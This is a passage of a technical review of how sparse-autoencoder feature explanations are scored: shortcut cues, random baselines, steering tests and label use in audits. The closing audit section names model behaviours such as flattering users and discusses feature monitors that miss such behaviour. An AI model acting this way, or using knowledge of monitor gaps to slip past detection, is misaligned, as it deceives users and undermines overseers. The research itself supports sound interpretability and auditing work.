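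Other test sets contain different cues. The table compares rules based on those cues with a scorer that uses the explanation, where such a scorer is available for the same texts. The metric is balanced accuracy for fuzzing and correlation for simulation.

| Test set | Rule | Rule's score | Scorer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, with EleutherAI's current software | Answer no if the token at position 24 is marked | 0.978 | – |
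| Simulation, on Neuronpedia's stored texts for GPT-2 small | Predict activity on the middle token only | 0.720 | 0.386 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Simulation, on OpenAI's texts for 400 neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

The position rule for simulation works because Neuronpedia cuts each stored text around the strongest activation. In a sample of 500 features, 91 per cent of active texts peaked on the ninth of their 17 tokens. The order rule works because OpenAI's files list the five top-activating texts before the random ones. GPT-4's input didn't include that order, so the order can't have raised its score. Even so, a rule that uses only which texts are active, and ignores their words, beats GPT-4's average score.

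SAEBench's detection test has no marks, so the counting rule can't be applied to it. Longer texts can also remove the position cue. The middle-token rule scores 0.003 on the stored Gemma texts, which have 127 tokens and peaks that can fall anywhere.

#### Splitting a simulation score

The order rule earns its score entirely by separating texts from one another. The study's split of a simulation score, mentioned earlier, shows how much of any score comes from this:

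r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_b is the correlation between the texts' true and predicted averages, and r_w is the correlation between tokens' true and predicted deviations from those averages. The first term is the contribution from variation within texts, and the second is the contribution from variation between them.

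In the earlier "don't stop" example, a simulator that predicts 8 on both active words scores 0.91, with 0.81 coming from within texts and 0.09 from between them (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The simulator that instead puts its predictions on "don't" and "won't" gets the same 0.09 for choosing the right texts but −0.27 within them, for a total of −0.18.

A predictor that gives every token in a text the same value can score at most η. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, η averages 0.288, well above the 0.160 that GPT-4's simulations scored. An explanation that correctly names a topic should get credit for predicting differences between texts. But a simulator could reach a pooled correlation of 0.2 on these texts without identifying which words matter.

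The split can also change what a comparison means. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons. That is 0.037 more than GPT-4, but 0.027 of the lead came from the between-text part of the score. The lead disappeared when the study compared the two models by rank correlation.

#### Whether scorers use the cues

A counting rule that beats a language model shows that the cue is available, but the evidence suggests that the model mostly doesn't rely on it. The study rebuilt the GPT-2 fuzzing texts so that the marks in inactive texts followed the same distribution as those in active ones. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance level, while the score from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Removing the cue also left one published comparison between two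 Gemma SAEs almost unchanged.

The results for position were mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was 4 points, which could be due to chance. Texts that peak away from the middle may be harder to judge for other reasons, but then Llama should have had more trouble with them too.

Training a scorer on Neuronpedia's stored texts is riskier because the scorer can learn to do well without the explanations. A small model trained on these texts reached a correlation of 0.438 on new features without explanations and 0.526 with them, so most of its performance didn't depend on the explanations.

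To see whether cues change the ranking of features, the study compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on the stored texts and on new texts cut at random positions. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The scores on the stored texts had a rank correlation of 0.51 with those of the middle-token rule, so the position cue did not dominate the ranking. This is weak reassurance, because the test may not be sensitive enough. When the study planted a position cue in half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials. It is therefore still unknown whether cues affect published rankings.

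Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on the new ones. A follow-up experiment found that the drop came from the length of the texts rather than the position cue. Cutting texts to 17 tokens instead of 64 raised scores by 0.084, while centring them on the peak had almost no effect.

Researchers should draw the marks in inactive texts from the same distribution as those in active texts, and cut texts at random positions. They should also keep the special token that begins every text, because without it GPT-2's activations were almost unrelated to the stored ones. For simulation scores, they should report the part earned within texts. They should compare every score with the scores on the same texts of the best rule that ignores the explanation and of a shuffled explanation, taken from another feature.

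On texts without the position cue, scores were much higher with the real explanation than with a shuffled one. Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one, and the real one scored higher for 46 of 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. So a simulation score can depend on the explanation, even if its absolute level is not very informative when the texts contain cues.

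### Random networks and random directions

A correct explanation can describe a feature that has nothing to do with what the model has learned. Researchers test for this by scoring features from untrained networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each set of trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. A third version was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so even repeats of the same token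 got unrelated vectors.

Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. On the largest model, the fuzzing AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Heap and colleagues based their tests on EleutherAI's software, so any cues in the marks should have been present in the control too, but they evidently weren't enough for a high score.

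Features in a random network can be easy to explain because the network still treats the same word similarly each time. A feature that is active only on the word "the" needs no learned computation, and the explanation "the word 'the'" would be correct. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over distinct tokens:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The average fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

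Some experiments did find a difference between trained and random networks. Anthropic's 2023 work on one-layer models found that automated scores separated the two well. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in their smallest model, and the gap narrowed as models grew. They also cite research on chess-playing models, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare, whereas many words and topics are. They argue that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

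#### Fixing part of the SAE at random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE instead. It trains SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with one of three restrictions. The "frozen decoder" keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value. The "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting value at 0.8 or above. The "frozen encoder" keeps the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature at their random starting values, so training can adjust only the threshold and the decoder.

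GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features from each SAE and predicted their activity on 50 active and 50 random inactive texts. For one common SAE design, the average accuracy was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. The researchers take the small gap as a sign that good scores don't show meaningful learning.

The soft-frozen result doesn't fully support that reading, for two reasons. First, the soft-frozen decoder's directions are not really random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned. That is far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space. Second, a detection score tests when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and both decoder restrictions leave the encoder free to learn.

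The frozen encoder is the fairer test, and its features did score lower. Only about 30 per cent of them scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Still, 30 per cent is a lot for patterns fixed at random. People similarly found patterns in most of BERT's random directions. The test was also easy. Hard negatives might widen the gap between trained and random SAEs, since a loose pattern should be harder to separate from near misses.

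The researchers describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Much like Heap and colleagues, they advise reporting a random baseline next to each score. A score of 0.88 looks impressive against 0.5 for guessing, but much less so if a largely random SAE scores the same.

### Scoring a feature without an explanation

The intruder test of Paulo and Belrose can help determine whether a low score comes from a poor explanation or from a feature with no clear pattern. The 2026 version of their study used 105 features instead of 56, and people's accuracy was 64 per cent, almost the same as before. Accuracy was above 80 per cent for a third of the features and below 30 per cent for one in seven. Most of these features therefore have a pattern that people can recognise, and when one of them has a poor explanation score, the cause is more likely to be the description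 or the scorer than the feature itself.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet again agreed closely with people, but the less capable Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of only 0.52 with human accuracy. On a smaller set of 40 features, the correlation between two people was 0.87. Models were somewhat less accurate than people, which reassuringly suggests that they weren't relying on patterns people can't see.

Paulo and Belrose also improved the score based on text embeddings, which takes less compute and measures whether an active text is closer, on average, to other active texts than to inactive ones. After they trained the embedding model on marked examples from about 300 features of another model, the score's correlation with human accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.78. They had chosen those features for their high fuzzing and detection scores, which may partly explain why the new score agrees so closely with fuzzing,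 at 0.87.

The intruder test can also show whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. Paulo and Belrose used five texts that all activate the feature, four from one decile of activation and one from another. If the feature were either on or off, with a single meaning, a model could only guess which text was the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found a text from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51 per cent of the time. It found a strong text among four weak ones only about 13 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Presumably, a strongly activating text is such a clear example of the pattern that the model picks one of the weaker texts instead.

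A test that uses no explanations still has the other problems. The intruder's marks fall on random tokens, while the marks in the other four texts fall on tokens that activate the feature. An evaluator might sometimes pick out the intruder because its marks look arbitrary, without recognising what the other four texts have in common. This would also raise the test's agreement with fuzzing, which uses marks in a similar way. Features that are active on a single word, as many in random networks are, should be the easiest for the evaluator, since the same word is marked in four of the five texts.

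## Whether a score predicts the effect of steering

An explanation can accurately describe a feature's activity without predicting what happens when someone changes the feature. A detection or fuzzing score depends only on the layers before the SAE, but the effect of steering depends on the layers after it. If a researcher replaced all the later layers, every explanation would keep its hit rate and false-alarm rate, but steering could have different effects.

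Steering also relies on a different part of the SAE. The encoder determines when a feature is active. In the simplest kind of steering, a researcher ignores the encoder and adds the feature's decoder direction d to the model's activation vector x:

steered x = x + α·m·d

Here m is usually the feature's highest observed activation, and α is a factor that the researcher chooses.

There are still reasons to expect a connection. Training fits each decoder direction to the texts on which the feature is active, and the model's later layers learned to process the activations that those texts produce. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on references to the bridge, and steering with it makes Claude write about the bridge. Experiments are needed to measure how often a feature's steering effect matches the texts that activate it.

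### Input-side and output-side features

Paulo and colleagues found a "reputation" feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B whose effect is easy to describe, although its input explanation has a detection score of only 0.6. The feature is active where the next words are likely to concern reputation. To describe those texts, an explainer would have to work out what leads a writer to bring up reputation, which is much of what the model computes. Someone who kept only features with high detection scores would discard this one.

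Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's activations into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on tokens in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from the list:

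output score = (1 − r/V)·p with the feature amplified − (1 − r/V)·p without

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the vocabulary size. If amplification raises a listed token's probability from almost zero to 0.8 and makes it the top-ranked token, the score is about 0.8.

One feature is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it did little until the model began to repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a moderate strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

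In samples of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. But a low input score doesn't mean a feature has a poor explanation. The "hair" feature, for example, could be active on a clear, easily described set of words that doesn't include "hair". So the split between the two scores doesn't show that well-explained features steer badly.

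### Testing explanations by intervening

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested OpenAI's neuron explanations by changing the neurons' values. For example, the researchers record a neuron's value while GPT-2 XL processes "The year after 2000 is", then insert that value while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They counted how often the answer changed as predicted, on tasks covering numbers, verb tenses, times and places.

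They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so they changed groups of neurons, from 1 to 100 per cent of a layer. They chose the groups in three ways: by the GPT-4 score of explanations that mention the concept, by how strongly the neurons responded to the concept's tokens and not to others, and at random. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones. Those chosen for explanations that mention numbers did better than random ones but far worse than neurons chosen by activity. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activity most closely matched the concept accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

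Activity was a useful guide to causal effects in this experiment, but the written explanations were not, perhaps simply because they produced many false alarms and misses. The result is evidence against using high simulation scores to pick neurons, but it doesn't show whether accurate explanations would have led to the right ones.

#### Scoring a description of the effect

For SAE features, Paulo and colleagues proposed an intervention score. An explainer describes how a feature changes the model's output, and a scorer then reads text generated with and without the intervention. If z is the explanation, the score is

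S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | unsteered text)].

Here p is the probability the scorer gives to the explanation after reading the text. If steering raises this probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, that pair of texts contributes ln(100), or about 4.6.

Paulo and colleagues compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe. They measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the next-token probabilities move on average. At equal strength, features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a randomly initialised one, and real explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

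Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Each feature had two explanations, one written from its inputs and scored by fuzzing, and one written from its effects and scored by intervention. The correlation suggests that features with unclear inputs have slightly clearer effects on average, but it doesn't measure whether a good input explanation predicts the effect of steering. All these features also came from layer 32 of 42, a depth at which Arad and colleagues found output-side features to be common.

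#### Faithfulness in *FADE*

Puri and colleagues do test the same explanation on both sides. Their clarity measure checks whether texts written from the explanation activate the feature, and their faithfulness measure checks whether activating the feature produces text that fits the explanation. The model continues random natural texts while the researchers set the feature to several multiples of its maximum activation. A language model then rates whether the concept appears in each continuation. If R₀ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any multiple, then

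faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀).

If steering raises the share from 0.10 to 0.40, faithfulness is 0.33. For neurons, the multiples include negative values, because a neuron may represent a concept by becoming less active.

A feature can score well on clarity, responsiveness and purity, which all concern its activity, and still score zero on faithfulness. Puri and colleagues warn that high clarity doesn't guarantee that a feature is causally involved. Faithfulness can be low either because the explanation is wrong or because the feature has little effect on what the model writes.

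Chance can also raise the faithfulness score, because the formula takes the best of several multiples. Suppose a feature has no effect, the concept appears in 10 per cent of continuations anyway, and a researcher generates ten continuations at each of five multiples. The highest of the five shares will average about 0.22, which gives a faithfulness of about 0.13. Generating more continuations would reduce this error, and it nearly disappears for concepts that rarely come up unprompted.

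#### Explanations written from the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares input explanations with two kinds written from a feature's effects. For one, an explainer reads the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes or suppresses most, as in the logit lens. For the other, it reads the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature.

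To test whether an explanation matched the effect of steering, the researchers generated one set of texts with the feature amplified and two sets with other, randomly chosen features amplified. A language model read the explanation and chose the set that seemed to match it. Guessing would succeed 33 per cent of the time. The results below are for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the main sequence of activations that runs through the layers.

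| Evidence given to the explainer | Correct set chosen, per cent |
|---|---|
| Texts on which the feature is active | 49.2 |
| Tokens promoted by the decoder direction | 56.5 |
| Tokens changed by amplifying the feature | 54.9 |

Input-based explanations predicted the effect of steering 16 points better than guessing, and output-based explanations did somewhat better still. Input-based explanations did better on a test of when the feature is active. Combining the kinds of evidence improved results on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single kind.

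The same study comes close to testing whether a higher simulation score helps with steering. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it included the explanations that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. These passed the activity test 89.8 per cent of the time, against 85.6 per cent for ordinary input explanations, but they still did worse than the output-based explanations on the steering test.

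The two kinds of explanation are often compatible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features on which both had passed both tests. The explanations were similar for 41 features and unrelated for only 13. For 23 features, the output explanation was a more general version of the other. For another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature is active in text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

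### Detection and steering side by side

People who steer with SAEs usually search a list of explanations for the concept they want and amplify the matching feature. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, with the concepts drawn from the SAE explanations on Neuronpedia. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the researchers used AUROC to measure how well each method told them apart. Some of the texts without the concept were hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

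To test steering, the researchers had the model answer ten ordinary instructions while they tried to steer it toward the concept. A judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering factor and the other half to measure the result.

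| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching explanation | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with the highest AUROC on training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a direction trained to detect the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

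The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst methods for steering. The two SAE rows are more relevant to explanation scores. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept, instead of the one whose explanation named it, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. An explanation that correctly named the concept for the better detector would have scored much higher, but a user who relied on that score to choose a feature would not have steered any better.

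This comparison is limited because both steering scores were so low that they left little room for a difference. The training texts used to choose features also contained no hard negatives, and half of them contained the concept, so the selection gave little weight to false alarms in natural text. Wu and colleagues also suspect that the concepts put SAEs at some disadvantage, because Neuronpedia's explanations often name particular words and miss more abstract patterns.

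#### Choosing features by their effects

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly on this benchmark because nobody had checked whether the chosen features affect the output. They steered with each feature and counted how many of its 20 promoted tokens appeared in a short text. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random did not produce a similar increase. The increase is partly a product of the method, since the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

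Their results on the AxBench concepts avoid this circularity. The table gives steering scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE features, as measured by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

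Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the improvement was present before they removed any features. They attribute the difference in baselines to different instructions or an unstable judge. Selection improves on their own baseline by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the average for LoRA covers all of them. Still, a single forward pass is enough to filter out many features that would have steered poorly, and explanation scores have not been shown to do the same.

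### Interpretability scores across 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) addressed the question most directly in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the detection score from SAEBench. In each SAE, they scored 1,000 features and steered with a random 100 of them, using the AxBench procedure.

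They compared the two scores with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of items and asks whether both scores put them in the same order. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

The AxBench results can serve as an example. Nine methods had both a detection and a steering score, which makes 36 pairs. The two scores agree on the order of 22 pairs and disagree on 14, so τ is 8/36, or 0.22. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. (The version in the study, τ_b, adds a correction for ties.)

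Across the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation (τ_b) between interpretability score and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The relation is real, but it is too weak to use for choosing between two SAEs.

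The rank correlation, τ_b, also varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 at 160 and 320 active features, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each group contains only 15 SAEs, so values up to about 0.37 in either direction could arise by chance. The average over the six groups was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Sparsity may therefore explain part of the overall correlation, if sparser SAEs tend to be both easier to explain and better for steering.

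#### After selecting features for steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues then kept only the features that change the model's next-token probabilities most. They measured how concentrated the probabilities are on the k most likely tokens:

C = −(1/k)·Σ log p

The sum runs over those k tokens. The researchers amplified one feature at a time and ranked features by how much C rose or fell. The table gives average steering scores.

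| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The averages in the last row are 13 to 41 per cent higher than those for the output score, which is less than the 52.5 per cent average gain that Wang, Hu and colleagues report. Their procedure may also make the new measure look better than it is, because they divided the ranked features into groups and kept the group that steered best.

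After selection, the relation with interpretability disappeared (τ_b = −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07). This second analysis replaced the steering score with the percentage gain from selection, so it shows that a high interpretability score doesn't identify the SAEs that benefit most from selection. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the features that steer best, but their results don't establish this. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE is better for steering both before and after selection, but it gains 100 per cent while the other gains 150 per cent.

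Neither analysis settles whether a single feature's interpretability score predicts how well it steers. Both compare average interpretability and steering scores across SAEs, but a user usually has one SAE and wants to choose among its features. Features with better explanations could steer better within every SAE even if the averages were unrelated. The averages could also be correlated without any such relationship among the features of each SAE. Averaging also removes much of the noise in individual scores, which can change a feature's rank from one random draw of texts to the next, so a single feature's published score may predict steering less well than an average would.

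### When activity does find features that steer

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, provide more encouraging evidence. They labelled features without a language model, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of feature and tag, they predicted the tag whenever the feature was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and scored the predictions with a version of F1. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the features from the 50 best-matching pairs that also passed an output-score threshold.

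On several forums, the steering scores were about as high as the LoRA scores reported for AxBench, but below those for prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. The chosen features steered better than random ones even when both groups kept their original Neuronpedia explanations, so the improvement came partly from the features, not just from clearer labels. Here, a score based only on activity helped find features that steer.

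This seems to contradict the AxBench result, in which the feature that best detected a concept steered no better, but the procedures differ. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, even when the SAE had no good match. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations and kept only the best, so they could ignore topics without a matching feature. Their topics may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The LoRA scores also come from a different set of concepts.

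Even with a good statistic, the highest-scoring features may not be the best ones for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features most closely associated with a behaviour was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. SAEs often split one concept among several features. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so ranking features by activity can leave out useful ones.

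### Why observed activity can't settle the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a theoretical reason for these mixed results. For example, suppose two internal quantities, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every text. One model's output is x₁ and another's is x₂. No amount of ordinary text can distinguish the models, because their activations and outputs always match. But adding 1 to x₁ alone raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

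The general result concerns the average first-order effect of a change, which Guo and colleagues call its attribution:

attribution = average of (change in activations) · (gradient of the output)

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small movement in each direction. If the average change is in a direction in which the activations on the observed texts never vary, the observations are compatible with any attribution, positive or negative. The proof assumes that the output could be any function from a broad class. For an actual network, a researcher can remove this uncertainty by computing the gradient.

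The assumption about direction mattered in the experiments, where each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members. Eleven points can vary in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those directions. A larger collection of texts would cover more directions, so the theorem doesn't always rule out learning about effects from observation.

#### Gradients against a probe

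Guo and colleagues tested four model-SAE pairs on tasks such as naming a country's language, antonyms and simple arithmetic. They set single features to zero and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. They predicted this change separately from the gradient and from a linear probe fitted to how the answer's log-probability varied with activity along the feature's direction at the end of the prompt.

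| Model | Gradient: correct sign, per cent | Probe: correct sign, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 35 |

The probe appears worse than chance mainly because a prediction of zero change counts as a wrong sign, and the probe often predicts zero. This happens because it uses only the last position of the prompt, while many features are active only at earlier positions. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction near zero.

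The probe also goes wrong for three other reasons. The output may respond nonlinearly to the feature, so that its slope across texts differs from its slope at any one text. Other quantities may vary with the feature in natural text but stay fixed when a researcher changes only the feature, as in the example with x₁ and x₂. An ablation changes the feature by an amount that varies from text to text and may be related to how sensitive the model is to the change. Guo and colleagues prove that these three effects account exactly for the gap between the probe's prediction and the attribution.

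Gradients were also better for choosing features. In 28 combinations of model and task, the feature with the largest gradient attribution had the largest steering effect 16 times. The feature with the largest probe coefficient did once, and the feature ranked highest by a statistical measure of importance did three times. These comparisons used changes about as large as the feature's maximum activation. At five times that size, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half of the true effect for most features. Anthropic's bridge experiment used ten times the maximum, so the effect of steering that strong has to be measured directly.

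#### What follows for explanation scores

The non-identification argument applies at least as strongly to explanation scores as to probes, because a probe is fitted to the model's outputs, while hit and false-alarm rates don't depend on them. So an explanation score alone can't guarantee the size or even the direction of a steering effect.

The score may still be useful as a predictor. The theorem concerns what observations could prove about any possible model, but trained models may link activity and effect in regular ways, and the results for Stack Exchange tags suggest that they sometimes do. Guo and colleagues tested no written explanations, so the probe's 17 to 35 per cent is not an estimate of how often an explanation would predict the right effect.

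### Hits and false alarms as separate predictors

None of these studies compares the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as separate predictors of steering. SAEBench's detection score and AUROC each combine the two, and the intervention tests measure neither. It is therefore unknown whether d-prime, the criterion or one of the two rates would predict steering better than the combined scores do.

Jørgensen and Hansen's tuning provides a hint. Let H′ be the share of tagged posts on which a feature is active, and F′ the share of untagged posts. Their version of F1 is then

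2H′ / (1 + H′ + F′(1 − π₀)/π₀),

where π₀ is an assumed base rate for the tag. They adjusted π₀ by hand according to how well the labels matched steered text, and settled on 0.001, which multiplies F′ by 999. Suppose one feature has an H′ of 0.90 and an F′ of 0.001, and another has 0.50 and 0.0001. With π₀ at 0.5, the first scores 0.95 and the second 0.67. With π₀ at 0.001, both score about 0.62.

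This formula treats the tag as the truth and the feature as the detector. If the tag is instead judged as an explanation of the feature, activity on untagged posts counts as a miss rather than a false alarm. The tuning thus favoured features that are active almost only on tagged posts, even if they are inactive on many posts about the topic. That would make sense for steering, since amplifying a feature that responds to several subjects may bring in the wrong one, while inactivity on some relevant posts needn't weaken a feature's effect.

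The pilot steering experiments by Choi and colleagues suggested instead that fewer false alarms were needed. Neither observation comes from a controlled comparison, and incomplete tags may have influenced Jørgensen and Hansen's choice. A proper test would measure both rates for several hundred features of one SAE, with enough inactive texts to detect small false-alarm rates, and then steer with each feature at the same strength.

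## Whether a score predicts usefulness in an audit

Auditors look for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They can use feature explanations, often called labels, in three ways, and a misleading label causes a different problem in each.

Some auditors suspect a particular behaviour and search the labels for it. They may never look at a relevant feature if its label doesn't mention the behaviour. An irrelevant feature whose label does mention it wastes their time or leads them to report a problem that doesn't exist. A search therefore depends on precision, which an ordinary detection test hardly measures for a rare feature.

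Other auditors start with a suspicious output and read the labels of the features active on it. They already know the features are active, so the hit rate is what matters, and detection tests measure it fairly well. But many features are active at once. If an auditor reads 50 labels for one token and their hit rates average 0.90, about five will name something that isn't in the text. Any of those five could mislead the auditor, and a label that leaves out what its feature responds to could make the auditor miss the one useful clue.

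An auditor can also choose a feature by its label and use it as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active. Once the monitor is running, only the feature's activity matters. A miss lets the behaviour through, while a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or blocks a harmless answer.

Some researchers already treat published labels with caution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, bases its own short labels on the texts that most strongly activate each feature and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check.

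### Searching 131,072 labels

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an SAE has 131,072 features, of which 20 track the behaviour an auditor is looking for. The labels correctly mention the behaviour for 80 per cent of those 20 features and wrongly mention it for 0.1 per cent of the rest. A search of the labels therefore returns about 16 right features and 131 wrong ones. The table shows how better labels would change the result.

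| Labels | Right features found | Wrong features found | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 131 | 11% |
| Name the behaviour for all 20 relevant features | 20 | 131 | 13% |
| Wrong for 0.05 per cent of the rest | 16 | 66 | 20% |
| Wrong for 0.012 per cent of the rest | 16 | 16 | 50% |

Filtering by explanation score could remove only the wrong results whose labels misdescribe the feature. Suppose 100 of the 131 wrong results have inaccurate labels. The other 31 have accurate labels, but their features are active on text about the behaviour and not when the model itself shows it. A filter that keeps 90 per cent of accurate labels and 10 per cent of inaccurate ones would leave about 52 features, of which about 14 would be right. Even a perfect filter would leave 47, of which 16 would be right, because the 31 wrong results with accurate labels would all pass.

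A real search has the further difficulty that many features share a label, as McCann found.

### Wrong labels and poor detectors

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B that detects Italian concepts with an AUROC of 0.989 but has the automated label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the labels for Italy would miss this excellent detector.

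Another feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature does not activate on the French phrase. A detection test on English text would confirm the label, so an auditor could reasonably expect the feature to detect mentions of living rooms in any language.

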